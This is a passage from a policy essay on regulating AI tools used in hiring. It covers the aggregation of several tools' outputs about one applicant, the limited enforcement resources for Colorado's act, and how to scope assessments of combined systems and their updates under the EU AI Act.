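The American cash rules also require a bank to add up the cash deposits it knows one person has made on the same day. If a customer makes three deposits of $4,000, the bank must report $12,000, whatever the customer's reasons. The duty to add up AI contributions should similarly fall on the employer, because it can see every tool that handles an application, while each vendor sees only its own. The employer could add up the outputs about one applicant for one vacancy.

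Neither the AI Act's rules for listed uses nor Colorado's act applies yet, so there can't be any fines under them for splitting up the work. The closest court cases are Uber, which involved a nominal human step, and SCHUFA, which involved work divided between two companies. In both cases, the court didn't have to decide why the company had arranged its work that way.

Colorado may also lack the staff to investigate complicated workflows. For the first fiscal year, the General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on the cases brought against developers and deployers. Those reports should show whether anyone is examining component makers.

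### The cost of assessing everything together

An employer also uses a calendar, a translation program and video-call software in hiring. If these were all part of one high-risk system, somebody would have to document and test them together.

Schnurr describes a harder case, in which a company gives all its staff a general AI assistant. The HR department ranks candidates by hand but uses the assistant to summarise CVs, and some employees also ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. A low threshold could turn many such companies into providers of high-risk systems, although they have built nothing. Schnurr thinks this could conflict with the act's proportionate approach. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and they have an interest in a narrow reading. The objection is still good for occasional summaries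 but weaker for comparisons, because an assistant that compares candidates' skills is evaluating them.

Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect, and the draft rule on combined systems adds to that concern. A small vendor might stop selling to employers if a customer's actions could make it lose an exemption.

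Updates create a further problem. If five vendors each update their product once a month, the combined system changes 60 times a year. Employers would put off useful updates if each one required a new assessment of the whole system. But if they assess each update separately, a long series of minor changes can turn the system into something very different, which amounts to splitting over time.

Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, but concedes that this would add to the burden. An annual check seems reasonable, plus an immediate one when a vendor changes an output that another tool depends on. Under that rule, the hospital would have tested its ward alarms as soon as the first vendor changed its risk ratings.

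The best way to limit the burden is to count a tool as part of the combined system only if a different result from it could change how the employer treats an applicant. This test would normally exclude the video-call software but include the program that extracts data from CVs, because the filter uses the extracted data. The program's maker need not take on every duty for the whole system, since the employer mainly needs to know how often the program makes mistakes and with which kinds of document.

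Even this limit would include some tools that nobody wants to regulate. An applicant whose application is discarded by a spam filter by mistake loses the job, just as one with a low score does. Legislators would still need a list of excluded technologies, with California's condition that the tool must not replace a human decision. That condition would prevent an employer from using its spam filter to reject applicants on purpose.
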